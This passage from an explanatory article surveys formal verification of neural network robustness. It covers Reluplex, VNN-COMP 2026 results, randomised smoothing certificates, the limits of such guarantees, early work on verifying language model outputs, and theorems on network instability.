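The second step fails because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although both depend on s and never take these values together. In a larger network, the verifier would repeat all three steps within each case until no undecided unit could affect the result. If the inputs range from 0.2 to 0.8 instead, the "off" case leads to the input (0.2, 0.2), where F = −0.1, a counterexample showing that the guarantee does not hold for this range.

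Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but in the worst case every known method takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The Reluplex method postpones splitting a unit until it has to, and it proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, or about 2×10⁹⁰ possible cases. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units.

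Newer tools also need fewer splits because they track how units depend on the input. In the example, h₂ never rises above the line ½(s − 0.8) while s is between 0.8 and 1.2, so y is at least s − (s − 0.8) = 0.8. This proves the label without any split.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of problems:

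| Networks | Parameters | Proven | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

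Katz and colleagues studied the same collision-avoidance networks. Some of the original proofs took days, while the competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

Network size does not reliably predict how hard a problem is to verify. Some problems for the large VGGNet16 network change only one pixel, while attention makes even tiny transformers hard to bound. Several sets exclude problems that were too easy, so these percentages are not the chance of verifying a typical image.

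A more representative figure comes from classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the images keep their correct label under any change of up to 2 of the 255 grey levels per pixel value. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network trained for that range labels 57.2% of the images correctly, and 35.5% provably keep their correct label. These guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy, since the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues measured had an accuracy of 95.25%.

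A wider version of the first network is slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved it robust on only 60.3% of images. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network, so the wider one may be just as robust. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit, using about 35 days of machine time without a result.

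A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition treats a reported proof as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, another entrant, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the organisers had already removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually be required to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

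Rounding can also make a guarantee fail. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so it can give an input very close to the boundary a different label than exact arithmetic would. The competition fixed which software ran the networks, so its verdicts are reproducible, but they may not hold for a different chip or number format.

### Majority vote over noisy copies

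Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It builds a new classifier, which adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that no change shorter than

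R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from the flat-boundary formula, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 because a standard normal variable falls below 2.326 with probability 0.99. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works by finding the original classifier that would be easiest to overturn, given these two probabilities. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. The flat-boundary formula places that boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input, which is 1.16 here. Moving the input by δ towards the boundary lowers the winning label's share of the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ||δ||/σ), which reaches one half exactly when the input reaches the boundary. Any other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share. The result holds for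 a boundary of any shape because it concerns the vote and not the original network, whose own boundary may still be very close to the input.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit. This leaves up to a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise it only to about 4.4σ.

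The noise has to be much longer than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194. The original network must learn to classify such pictures, and this costs accuracy. The 2019 results on ImageNet were:

| Certified radius | σ | Accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
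| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 grey levels each, or 100 of them by 25. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on hardware of the time. Classifying a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to decide for 12% of pictures.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods can guarantee that a label stays the same, but not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat as a dog, a verifier may prove that it will give the same wrong label to every similar picture. A large certified radius can even be harmful. In one example from Paiton and colleagues, an image of a ship could pass for a car after a change of length 1.12. A classifier with a certified radius of 1.16 around the original image would still have to label the changed image a ship.

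A guarantee also covers only the changes in the set it was proved for. Even shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by a large amount, which puts the new picture far outside a small ball around the original. Verifiers can handle camera movement if someone describes the resulting pictures as a set, but these sets are still very small. One group of competition problems used movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

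A certified radius also does not limit the failure probability under ordinary noise. In thousands of dimensions, even weak noise usually moves the input far outside the certified ball, and the certificate would still hold if the classifier failed on almost every input there.

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two wordings. Deleting "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol" produces advice that could kill someone, while a harmless paraphrase may share no words with the original. The sentence classifiers in the competition work around this by using embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all their embeddings. The verifier then had to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label.

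The winner settled all 1,080 of these boxes and found counterexamples in 61% of them. Some of the counterexamples may be inputs that no user could produce, because a point in a box need not be the embedding of a real sentence. A paraphrase that the researchers did not generate may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

### Attempts with language models

A method that can only run the model cannot, in practice, guarantee anything about every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that such a method may have to try them all. It recommends restricting the guarantee to a set of texts with a formal description, such as a simple grammar. It also argues against Lipschitz limits for language models, because they are based on distances between embeddings rather than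 texts and become looser with every layer. Enforcing a low limit would also stop attention from switching sharply between tokens, which some tasks require.

Proofs about a model's internal activations are possible on a small scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about attention heads in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, stay true when the input changes slightly. In the model's second layer, for changes of size 0.001, its method certified 47.9% of 480 cases, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, an established method of bounding networks. The cases came from only five text samples, and none of the certificates covers whether the model's answer is harmful.

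For a single prompt, an engineer can in principle put guaranteed limits on the failure probability, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If the answers examined have a combined probability of 97%, including 1% for harmful ones, the failure probability lies between 1% and 4%, depending on how much of the unexamined 3% is harmful. This becomes impractical for long answers. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.003%, so even a long list of answers may leave nearly all of the probability unexamined. Work on verifying language models' outputs is recent and includes *BEAVER* (2025), a deterministic verifier, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), which uses a logic for stating the probability of sequences of events.

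### Stable networks that training does not find

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that for some classification problems, better training cannot make a network both accurate and easy to guarantee if its size is fixed in advance. Given enough examples, some network of the chosen size labels all the training and validation data correctly. But for every network of that size, however it is trained, there is a single tiny change to at most two input values that makes it fail on at least q of those examples. Some network of a different size is correct on every example and in a small neighbourhood around each.

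One explanation for the instability is that a small change can reverse features that predict the label well. This agrees with the predictive-features account of why boundaries lie close to images. Adversarial training does not help in these problems because no network of the chosen size is stable on all the data.

How much this implies for real classifiers depends on what counts as enough examples. For hidden layers of widths N₁, N₂ and so on, the theorem requires at least

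C × q^(3/2) × [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)

examples, where C is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. It also requires at least C/p³ examples for the result to hold with a probability above 1 − p. Take C = 1 for illustration, with p = 0.1 and q = 1. One hidden layer of 99 units then requires 1,000 examples, three such layers require a billion, and ten require 10³⁰. The theorem therefore covers small networks with a great deal of data, and most deep networks are far outside it.

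The guaranteed number of failures is also small. With one layer of 99 units, it is one in a dataset of 1,000 examples and 100 in a dataset of a million. Because the guaranteed share shrinks as the dataset grows, the theorem does not support Bastounis and colleagues' broader description of trained networks as "universally unstable".

The stable network also offers little practical protection. With 1,000 training examples and the same values of C and p, the theorem guarantees correct output only for inputs within 10⁻¹⁶ of a training example, a change too small to represent in 32-bit arithmetic when the input value is near 1. Because the stable network is not one of the networks of the chosen size, the result is more about what a network of limited size can represent than about a fault in training. A second theorem, which does concern computation, shows that for some standard training problems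 a near-optimal network exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can find it with probability above one half.

Neither theorem rules out useful guarantees for particular tasks. The CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a fixed size and was trained using a procedure designed for verification, is provably stable on 66% of its test images, although only for changes of two grey levels.
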